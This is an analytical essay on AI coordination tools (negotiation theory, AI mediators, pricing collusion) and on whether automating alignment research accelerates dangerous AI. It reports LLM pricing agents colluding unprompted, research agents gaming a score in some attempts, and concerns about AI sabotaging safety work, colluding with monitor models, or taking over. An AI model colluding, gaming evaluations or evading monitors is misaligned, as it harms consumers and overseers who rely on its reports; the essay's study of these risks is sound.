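People who judge a situation accurately can still fail to reach a deal that would help them all, or can reach one at everyone else's expense. Tools that make agreements easier to reach, keep private and enforce could lead to more deals of both kinds. In Forethought's podcast episode *AI for civilizational sanity*, Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt discuss which kind is more likely.

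### The hopeful case

AI delegates could search for deals and then forget the secrets they heard, while AI inspectors checked that everyone kept their promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives biological weapons as an example. All major countries would probably prefer a world where nobody develops them, but they have no easy way to check on one another.

Suppose two AI companies want to stop racing, and their deal has to cover ten issues, such as computing limits, safety tests and profit sharing. With four options for each issue, there are more than a million possible packages. People might discuss five of them, while AI delegates could search the rest. Forethought hopes such tools would help companies and nations find alternatives to racing that all of them prefer.

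The size of the potential gains might also make rivals more willing to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if leaders understood how much everyone could gain from a well-managed intelligence explosion, they might care more about managing it well and less about getting a slightly bigger share.

### Cliques, threats and permanent promises

Small groups with clear interests already find it easier than the public to recognise what they have in common and act on it. Forethought's 2026 sketches of coordination tools warn that AI companies could use such tools to collude against the rest of society, or that a few people could use them to plot a coup. The sketches also warn that the tools could encourage ordinary selfishness. If software enforced every bargain, people would rely less on each other's goodwill and so have less reason to behave decently.

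Conspirators have to worry that one of them will talk or back out. A system that checked each member's loyalty without exposing the plot would solve this problem in the same way that an AI inspector solves the problem of distrust between two rivals.

Commitment devices could also make extortion easier. Terrible threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them. AI could make such threats credible by carrying them out automatically. Forethought warns of a race to extort opponents. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that blackmail favours reckless groups, since a group that values many lives, including those of its own members, can't credibly threaten to destroy them.

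A government could deter a blackmailer who hadn't yet made the threat by irrevocably committing never to give in. But if each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, the machines carry out a disaster that neither side wanted.

Even a friendly agreement could last too long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots" that enforce a bargain indefinitely, even if both parties come to regret it. A treaty that the parties had to renew every five years would be less reliable but would let them correct a mistake. This seems a good trade for any agreement made while people are still learning what advanced AI can do.

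### Why rational people miss good deals

According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, mentioned earlier, even perfectly rational people will miss some good deals because of bluffing unless an outsider subsidises them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for one buyer, one seller and one object, provided that the ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible. They also showed how to find the best procedure that both people would join willingly and that needs no outside money.

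In the standard example, each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If trade took place whenever it was worthwhile, the average gain would be 1/6, counting meetings with no worthwhile trade as zero.

Suppose the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If a buyer who values the object at 0.8 faces an honest seller, bidding 0.8 gives the buyer an expected gain of 0.16. Bidding 0.53 raises it to about 0.21, because the lower price more than makes up for the deals the buyer loses. The seller has the same kind of reason to ask for too much.

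If *v* is the buyer's value and *c* is the seller's, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone) in which the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. They then trade only when

v − c ≥ 1/4

A buyer who values an item at 0.8 would bid about 0.62, and a seller who values it at 0.6 would ask for 0.65, so they would miss a deal worth 0.2.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no workable procedure has a higher average gain in this example. The chance of a gap of size *x* between the two values is proportional to 1 − *x*, so the average gain is

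∫ x(1 − x) dx, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

This is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones.

Getting the remaining 16% would require paying people to be honest. One way is to have the buyer pay the seller's value and the seller receive the buyer's value. Neither could then improve their price by lying, but each would receive the entire gain from the trade, so an outsider would have to pay for one of the two gains, which averages 1/6. A textbook account, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, shows that any procedure that secured every worthwhile trade would face the same shortfall.

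Other cases can be much worse. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best workable procedure always captures at least half the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had shown only that the guarantee lay between 31.7% and 73.6%.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the seller would always accept 50 and the buyer would always pay 60, they can trade at 55. Two AI companies may be in this position if slowing down together would clearly make both safer. Their main problem would then be trusting each other to comply, and inspection can help with that. They could still bluff about who should give up more.

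### What an AI mediator can change

The theorem's proof already covers a broker who hears both sides in confidence, so a neutral AI in that role faces the same limit. Greater intelligence doesn't help if the AI still has to rely on what each side chooses to reveal. Forgetting the secrets afterwards reassures both sides that nobody will use the information against them later, but they can still get a better price in the current deal by lying.

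The result changes if the mediator can verify the traders' values. In the standard example, an AI mediator that knew both values could arrange every worthwhile trade and split the gain, raising the average total gain by about 19%. Verifying just one value would be enough to secure every such trade. If the mediator knew the seller's value, it could set the price there, and the buyer would accept whenever the trade was worthwhile. But the buyer would then get the whole gain. The seller could expect about 0.07 from bluffing and nothing from this arrangement, so she would probably refuse the inspection unless the buyer agreed to one too.

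Some private information is also much easier to verify than the rest. An inspector might work out from records how much computing power a company has used, but can't look up how much a government fears its rival or would give up to avoid a war.

A LessWrong reader suggested that mediators accept the unavoidable loss and reward honesty, which seems right. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that any bargaining game has an honest version with the same results, because the mediator can ask both sides for their true values and then bluff on their behalf. An AI mediator could therefore remove the need to lie, but it would arrange no more deals than the best game with bluffing.

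One of the sketches' writers replied that reputation, repeated dealings, more parties and more issues might all reduce the loss, but had no theorem to cite. Economists have found some support for this. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) derives conditions under which repeated trade can be fully efficient. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study when trade in two assets can be fully efficient. These remedies help less with a one-off treaty between two superpowers.

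The same writer hoped that real people, who aren't perfectly rational, might fail to find the most profitable lie. That hope is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because a good AI adviser could find that lie for them.

### Tournaments between AI negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and repeatedly improved instructions for language-model negotiators. The organisers ran about 120,000 negotiations between these agents, in several scenarios with different goals. Warmth, dominance and planning mattered to the results, much as theories of human negotiation suggest.

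A negotiator that does well with one partner may fail in a market, and a test with only two negotiators would miss this. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares nine kinds of negotiating software in a tournament, then extends it to nine agents based on language models. One agent, which had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations, made far fewer deals once other agents on its own side of the market competed for the same scarce demand. Training it against rivals prevented that collapse, but the retrained agent then failed because the input values it received in the tournament didn't match those it had seen in training.

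The long-running Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has also moved towards more realistic tests. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes one league in which agents made a series of linked deals with different opponents, and another in which they bought raw materials and sold finished goods at the same time. In a pilot, people negotiated against AI agents for a €1,000 prize pool in scenarios that included sharing out survival tools on an island.

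Language models also leave some deals unmade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) finds that even the strongest agents miss some of the possible gains, as the theorem would predict. So far, these experiments support the claim that AI can handle many negotiations. They are much weaker evidence that it can remove the conflicts of interest that make negotiation difficult.

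### Helping groups agree

AI mediation looks more promising when people mainly need to understand one another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote down their view on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the broadest predicted support, collected criticisms and wrote a revised version.

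More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together. The advantage is modest, but software can serve many more groups at once.

Later designs are meant to do more of a facilitator's work. Forethought's fast-facilitation tool would interview 3 to 300 people privately and revise its proposals in response to their complaints. Services such as Chord already offer some facilitation. Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like* groups AI mediators with proposals for dividing resources fairly and designing more efficient taxes. It also mentions warnings that AI-assisted cooperation could threaten democracy.

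People in a discussion experiment have little reason to lie about their opinions. If the final statement determined which town got a hospital, participants might exaggerate their objections to get better terms. A stronger test of AI mediation would give participants a real conflict over money and compare what they told the mediator with what they wanted.

### When AI sellers keep prices high

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple trial-and-error algorithms competed repeatedly in a simulated market and learned to charge more than the competitive price.

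Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in markets with only a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices, and that agents behaved similarly in auctions.

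Agents can also avoid competition by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulated market in which language models, acting as companies, chose how much of each of several products to make. The models divided the market between them.

An invented example shows how fear of a price war can keep prices high. Two companies each earn 10 a month by charging a high price. A company that undercuts the other earns 18 a month until its rival notices, and then a price war leaves both with 4 a month. If the rival notices after one month, the undercutter has gained 8 compared with keeping its price high, but it then loses 6 a month, so it is worse off overall by the second month of the price war. If the rival takes a year to notice, the undercutter has gained 96, and the price war has to last more than 16 months to cancel that gain.

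AI that quickly detects cheating helps hold a cartel together, just as it would help hold an arms treaty together. An agreement between AI companies to slow down even has the form of a cartel, since competitors are agreeing to produce less. The difference is in the effect on outsiders, because a cartel makes them pay more, while a slowdown may make them much safer. A tool designed only around what its users want can't distinguish between the two kinds of agreement.

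These experiments also show that language models can collude without special coordination tools, so refusing to build the tools wouldn't prevent collusion. It is less clear how well collusion would survive in real markets, with more sellers and different AI models. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites work on the fragility of collusion between AI agents and a proposal to require certification before such agents make market decisions.

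### Tools that favour the broad group

Forethought proposes developing "defence-favoured" coordination tools, which should help people protect themselves more than they help a clique exploit them. Forethought isn't sure which designs would achieve this, but it suggests several ways to make that more likely.

Openness can make a coordination tool favour cooperation over collusion. A discussion tool that publishes its records can help a town choose a budget but is of little use for planning a coup. Wide access can also help. Forethought describes "charter tech" that would search constitutions, company rules and treaties for loopholes. If only a few people had it, they could exploit the loopholes, but wide access would let others find and close them first. Some tools would also help the public directly, for example by letting oversight bodies compare an institution's public claims with its internal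 records. Forethought thinks such a tool might have helped in the British Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people were wrongly prosecuted because of a faulty computer system.

Easier coordination helps the public most when many people each suffer a small loss. Suppose three companies collude and overcharge ten million customers by £1 each. Each company gains more than £3 million, while no customer has much reason to spend an afternoon on a complaint. If AI delegates could find all the victims and bring a joint claim for 10p per person, the customers could recover £10 million at a cost of £1 million. Easier communication helps the three companies less, because they can already talk to one another. They would gain more from secrecy and from ways to hold each other to the plan.

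This suggests that cheap, open tools will tend to favour broad groups, while confidential tools and strong commitment devices will be more useful to cliques. But some of the most valuable agreements, including treaties between rivals, also need confidentiality and commitment. Forethought faces the same problem with its matchmaking tools. Governments and companies can use visible requests for surveillance, while criminals can use completely private ones to find partners. Forethought suggests a filter that controls who sees what, but doesn't yet know how it should work.

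They also argue that coordination tools are almost certain to arrive anyway, so careful people should get involved early. This is convincing for negotiation and facilitation, which businesses already want, but less so for confidential monitoring, because the same writers expect businesses to invest too little in it without help from governments or charities. Whether monitoring tools arrive soon may therefore depend on a deliberate decision to speed them up, and people should be more cautious about making that decision.

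Access could be unequal even if nobody intended it. AI tools may need a lot of computing power to negotiate well, so wealthy users could benefit first. Forethought recommends concentrating on very large groups and international diplomacy, where adoption may otherwise be slow.

### Objections from readers

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that honest AI delegates might put their users at a disadvantage against human negotiators who exaggerated and later backed out of agreements. People would then avoid the delegates or pay for dishonest ones. One of the writers replied that an honest delegate could still keep secrets, and that it could earn a better reputation than any individual because it would take part in so many negotiations. That is a good answer once many people use the same delegate, but its first users would not have the benefit of that reputation.

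Another reader worried that an attacker or a misaligned system could gain a great deal of influence by manipulating AI systems that negotiate, arbitrate, monitor compliance and hold information about what everyone wants. The writer was more concerned about attackers for now, and suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main system and investigating any disagreements. A further comment pointed out that advanced misaligned systems might easily coordinate with older, more obedient ones, in which case running two models would offer less protection than it seems to.

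Readers also asked how a monitoring system could handle convincing fake evidence. The writer considered this one of the hardest technical problems and suggested that an inspector might need cameras or robots to investigate for itself. A reader replied that cameras can't show what people meant by a promise, or whether a series of actions complies with an agreement or evades it.

### How to find out which side gains

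Most of the negotiation results described here measure how well the negotiators did, so they don't show whether the tools help or harm everyone else. A better experiment would include people who are affected by a deal but take no part in negotiating it. For example, researchers could set up a market with three sellers and thirty buyers, then give AI delegates to the sellers, to the buyers, to both or to nobody. If prices were higher when both sides had delegates than when neither did, the tools would have helped the smaller group more. Repeating the experiment with public and private communication would show how much openness matters.

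Researchers can't run a realistic experiment on coups, but they could ask commercial delegates to help with simulated conspiracies and measure how often the delegates refuse. They could also give some of the conspirators a reason to inform on the others, and test whether confidential monitoring makes them less likely to inform.

Useful evidence from outside the laboratory would include who adopts these tools first and whether prices rise in markets where several sellers use AI. The number of cartels that regulators catch would be a poor guide, because a fall could mean that companies were colluding less or hiding it better.

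## Does automating safety research also speed up dangerous AI?

A system that automates safety research could do harm even when careful people use it, whereas a negotiation tool is dangerous mainly when the wrong people use it. This is because most of what the research system has to learn is how to do AI research. Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers (people who make AI more powerful) both read papers, write training code, run experiments and try to work out why results were disappointing. An AI system that can do this work for one group can probably do most of it for the other.

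Builders also can't easily avoid this problem by automating only "alignment" research. *Defining alignment research* points out that research is hard to classify by its effects. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it safer, but it also makes the model better at other tasks, including AI research.

### An earlier tool against an earlier danger

In the 2025 appendices, Forethought treats negotiation tools and research tools differently. A negotiation tool might bring advanced AI closer by adding to AI hype and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so the decision to build such a tool should depend on its other effects.

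For a research tool, the builder has to compare the benefit of having it sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI came later. In symbols, the effort is worthwhile if

b × s > v × d

where *s* is how many months sooner the tool arrives, *b* is the benefit of each of those months, *d* is how many months sooner dangerous AI arrives, and *v* is the value of each month of preparation lost.

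Suppose a team gets an automated safety researcher six months sooner but also brings dangerous AI one week closer. The effort is worthwhile if a month with the tool does more than about 1/26 as much good as an extra month of preparation. If the team instead brings dangerous AI three months closer, a month with the tool has to do more than half as much good.

This comparison applies to a small team too, even if its effect on AI progress is tiny. If the team brings the tool forward by a tenth as much as a large team would, it probably brings the danger forward by about a tenth as much too, so the comparison gives the same answer.

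Nobody has measured any of the four quantities. The value of *s* depends on what companies would have built anyway, and *b* on whether the tool can solve the alignment problems that matter most. Estimating *v* requires predicting what governments and researchers would do with an extra month. The spillover, *d*, may be the easiest to study. Researchers could improve an AI agent's performance on safety research, then test how much better it had become at capabilities research. This would measure the shared skill, but they would still have to estimate how many months that skill was worth.

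Spillover also weakens the argument that a small speed-up can decide a close race. In the earlier DNA-screening example, a 3-month speed-up raised the protective tool's chance of coming first from 0.37 to 0.57. If a safety-research tool had the same starting odds and speed-up but also brought the danger one month closer, its chance would rise only to 0.50. With three months of spillover, its chance would stay at 0.37, and people would have three months less to prepare every other defence.

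Forethought argues that no matter how much someone dislikes shorter timelines, a tool's benefits will probably outweigh that harm in some circumstances. It also argues that going without AI tools will become a greater disadvantage as AI does more of the world's important work. Both points are plausible, but they don't settle whether an automated safety researcher is worth building now.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

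Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), the best-known work making a similar case, argues for using AI labour to help people handle the alignment problem without waiting for human researchers to make radical progress first. In a footnote, Carlsmith describes a forthcoming piece by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt as taking a very similar view.

Carlsmith wants AI to strengthen three "security factors": safety progress (the ability to develop more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when necessary). Automated alignment research mainly helps with safety progress. Forecasting could help with risk evaluation, and treaty inspection with capability restraint.

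He describes two feedback loops. The capabilities loop could drive an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, people strengthen the security factors using AI they can already trust, which lets them use more capable AI safely. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

An invented example shows why Carlsmith thinks human safety researchers can't keep up alone. Suppose AI can instantly do 90% of the work in capabilities research but only half of the work in safety research. Capabilities research then goes ten times as fast, and safety research only twice as fast. Unless society holds capabilities research back for a long time, which he thinks would be difficult, AI soon becomes too powerful to control.

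This is a strong argument for automating safety research if capabilities research will be automated anyway, but it is weaker for a tool that would itself make that happen sooner.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but, given people's precautions, cannot take over. A pause during that period could be especially valuable because AI could do much of the work. On this view, *v* depends on which months people lose. Leaving the sweet spot a month sooner could do great harm, even if reaching it a month sooner does little. A tool for automating research might hasten both. Carlsmith isn't sure the sweet spot exists, or that it would last long enough to help.

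Some people reject the whole approach because they think AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment themselves. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and say that people would first need to enhance human intelligence, which would probably require a long global pause.

His own main concerns are that people may fail to evaluate AI's safety work, that AI may deliberately sabotage it, and that AI good enough to do it may also be able to take over. He still thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour now, and he would want much stronger evidence before relying only on restraint or human research.

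### An excuse to go faster

A company that wants to build a more powerful model can say that it needs the model for safety research. Carlsmith mentions this danger, which he calls "cover", in a footnote. It deserves more attention because the next model will nearly always look like a better safety researcher than the current one, which gives the company a reason to keep building instead of stopping to use the model it has.

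Carlsmith says in the main essay that plans to race ahead and slow down at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism". Racing creates momentum, and companies that have practised holding back may find it easier to do so again. He therefore doesn't assume that people should save all their restraint for the sweet spot.

AI companies said they would redirect AI labour to alignment and security during the most dangerous period, but when 80,000 Hours discussed this plan with Ajeya Cotra in October 2025, none had committed a particular share of that labour.

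A number would help, but a company could still call much of its ordinary research "safety". A commitment not to train the next model until outsiders had confirmed particular safety results would be harder to evade. Without a commitment like that, the promise of automated safety work could raise *d* even if companies learned nothing from the tool about building more powerful AI.

### What automated researchers can do with a score

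The most direct evidence that AI can do useful alignment work comes from an August 2026 experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Chen was in Anthropic's fellows programme, and Kirchner worked at Anthropic. The researchers asked AI agents to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

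Each problem had three to five public benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train the target model, tested them and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate evaluator rejected methods that made the target model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

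To reward improvement across all the benchmarks, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed on each, then took the geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%. Failing to improve on even one benchmark would reduce the score to zero.

The agents reduced all ten problems. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and their selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the treated models did better in almost every comparison.

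For seven of the problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting new agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which would include some lucky results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Even if people would have outperformed the agents with more attempts, companies could afford many more attempts by AI.

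A smaller test came closer to using one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

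The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor caught agents that weren't trying very hard to escape detection, so the low rate is only limited reassurance about agents that would try harder.

The experiment suggests that *b* could be substantial for known problems with good tests. It also gives a reason to worry about *d*, because much of capabilities research consists of proposing a training method, running it and trying to raise a score. The agents had to preserve general ability, but the researchers didn't test whether the same system could increase it.

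### What they can't yet do without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8 but gave it no score to optimize. One of its two research questions was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting changes in data that could make a model unreliable.

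Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, along with computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the unpublished papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the agents' literature reviews and thought their first hypotheses reasonable, but the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

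AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same weaknesses when it repeated one of the projects.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team doubt that runaway AI progress is imminent. But these biases probably don't explain the rejections, because the papers had large faults.

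In the two experiments, agents with the same underlying model did well when people supplied a score and badly when the agents had to judge what was worth finding out. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference. Poor judgement should slow capabilities research too. But capabilities researchers have plenty of clear scores to aim at, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

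### When nobody notices the mistake

The two rejected papers did little harm because the graders had spent months on the same questions and could see what was wrong with them. People evaluating safety research on a new kind of AI may not have that experience.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive anyone. People would at least know they had a problem if the agents failed to find a way to align the next model, but if a hidden mistake runs through the agents' research, people may release a misaligned model because they believe it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen in important alignment research tasks because the work is hard to supervise.

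Suppose a safety assessment rests on ten studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. A thousand more studies based on that assumption would make the assessment look stronger without making it more reliable. The tool's benefit, *b*, could then be negative.

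Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. In a reply to a comment on the essay on LessWrong, he compared much of alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where human evaluation has a better record than in philosophy or predictions about the distant future. He expected people to be able to automate this research by the time they could automate those sciences. This seems right, but it leaves open whether they can automate the harder part in time.

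A few months before he graded the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, David Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the main difficulty was turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which ones mattered. He doubted that AI would replace human judgement on these tasks within 18 months. The agent he graded fits that prediction, but one paper graded by someone who already held this view is modest evidence for it.

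### Three types of automated alignment work

In his November 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three types to help decide which parts people should speed up. He acknowledges that the types overlap.

| Type | What AI would do | Connection to capabilities research | What Cotton-Barratt recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Design and run experiments aimed at a chosen goal | Needs nearly the same abilities | Don't make speeding it up a priority; prepare better measures for it to use |
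| Conceptual research | Work out what alignment means, how to achieve it and how to measure it | Could contribute to some dangerous technologies | Probably speed it up, with data, benchmarks and supporting software |
| Direct work | Make a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data | He gives no overall estimate | Design ways for AI to help, and improve its judgement on these tasks |

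Companies will probably automate empirical research soon anyway, because they want the same abilities for capabilities research, so outsiders who speed it up may gain little and add to the danger. Anthropic's experiment was mostly empirical research, with some direct work, since people chose the benchmarks and agents searched for training methods that improved the scores. Cotton-Barratt counts choosing benchmarks as conceptual work. Someone outside the companies might therefore do more good by designing a better test for deception than by building another agent to raise scores on existing tests.

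Better scores could still be misleading. Cotton-Barratt thinks people might be better at designing a training process that produces aligned AI than at measuring whether the AI is aligned. If so, they could produce a safer system by following their best understanding of training than by optimising the available score.

Direct work could eventually include AI that helps align itself. Cotton-Barratt imagines a model that already cares somewhat about being aligned and considers each change training would make before accepting it. This would use the model's full intelligence, but developers would have to be confident it was honest and well-meaning enough at the start.

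He expects good automated conceptual research to largely solve the alignment problem, because it could then guide the other two types. Empirical and direct work would mainly keep AI safe until then. If the greatest danger comes from AI that can plan well in unfamiliar situations, he thinks even a modest acceleration of conceptual research could solve alignment before such AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt calls speeding up conceptual research "somewhat fraught" and also says that the solution and the danger would depend on similar abilities. Better training for open-ended reasoning might produce a better alignment researcher and a better strategist for seizing power at the same time. If both arrived three months sooner, their order wouldn't change. The acceleration helps only if it brings the alignment researcher forward by more than the dangerous strategist. Builders should therefore prefer data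 and tests that are specific to alignment over general training in strategy.

### Attack and defence

Security tools have a more familiar dual-use problem. A system that finds weaknesses in software can help a company fix them or help a criminal exploit them, so the outcome depends heavily on who has it first and how quickly they can act. If a company needs two weeks to write a fix and its customers need six more to install it, a four-week head start may leave many of them exposed. This is already a problem, as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents showed.

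Defenders can gain a more lasting advantage if AI helps them prove mathematically that important software has no weaknesses of a certain kind. Carlsmith thinks doing this for enough software could greatly improve security. Protecting AI models from theft could also slow the spread of dangerous AI, in which case *d* would be negative. But he notes that if rival countries rely on being able to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects, better security could take that ability away.

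In biology, tools differ more in how much they help attackers as well as defenders. Quicker diagnosis, better protective equipment and outbreak monitoring mostly help defenders. AI that gives detailed advice on biological research could help people develop treatments or do harm. Developers can reduce the danger by building the more defensive tools first and giving vetted researchers early access to the others. Defenders would still need a long head start, because manufacturing and distributing a treatment may take months after AI has helped design it.
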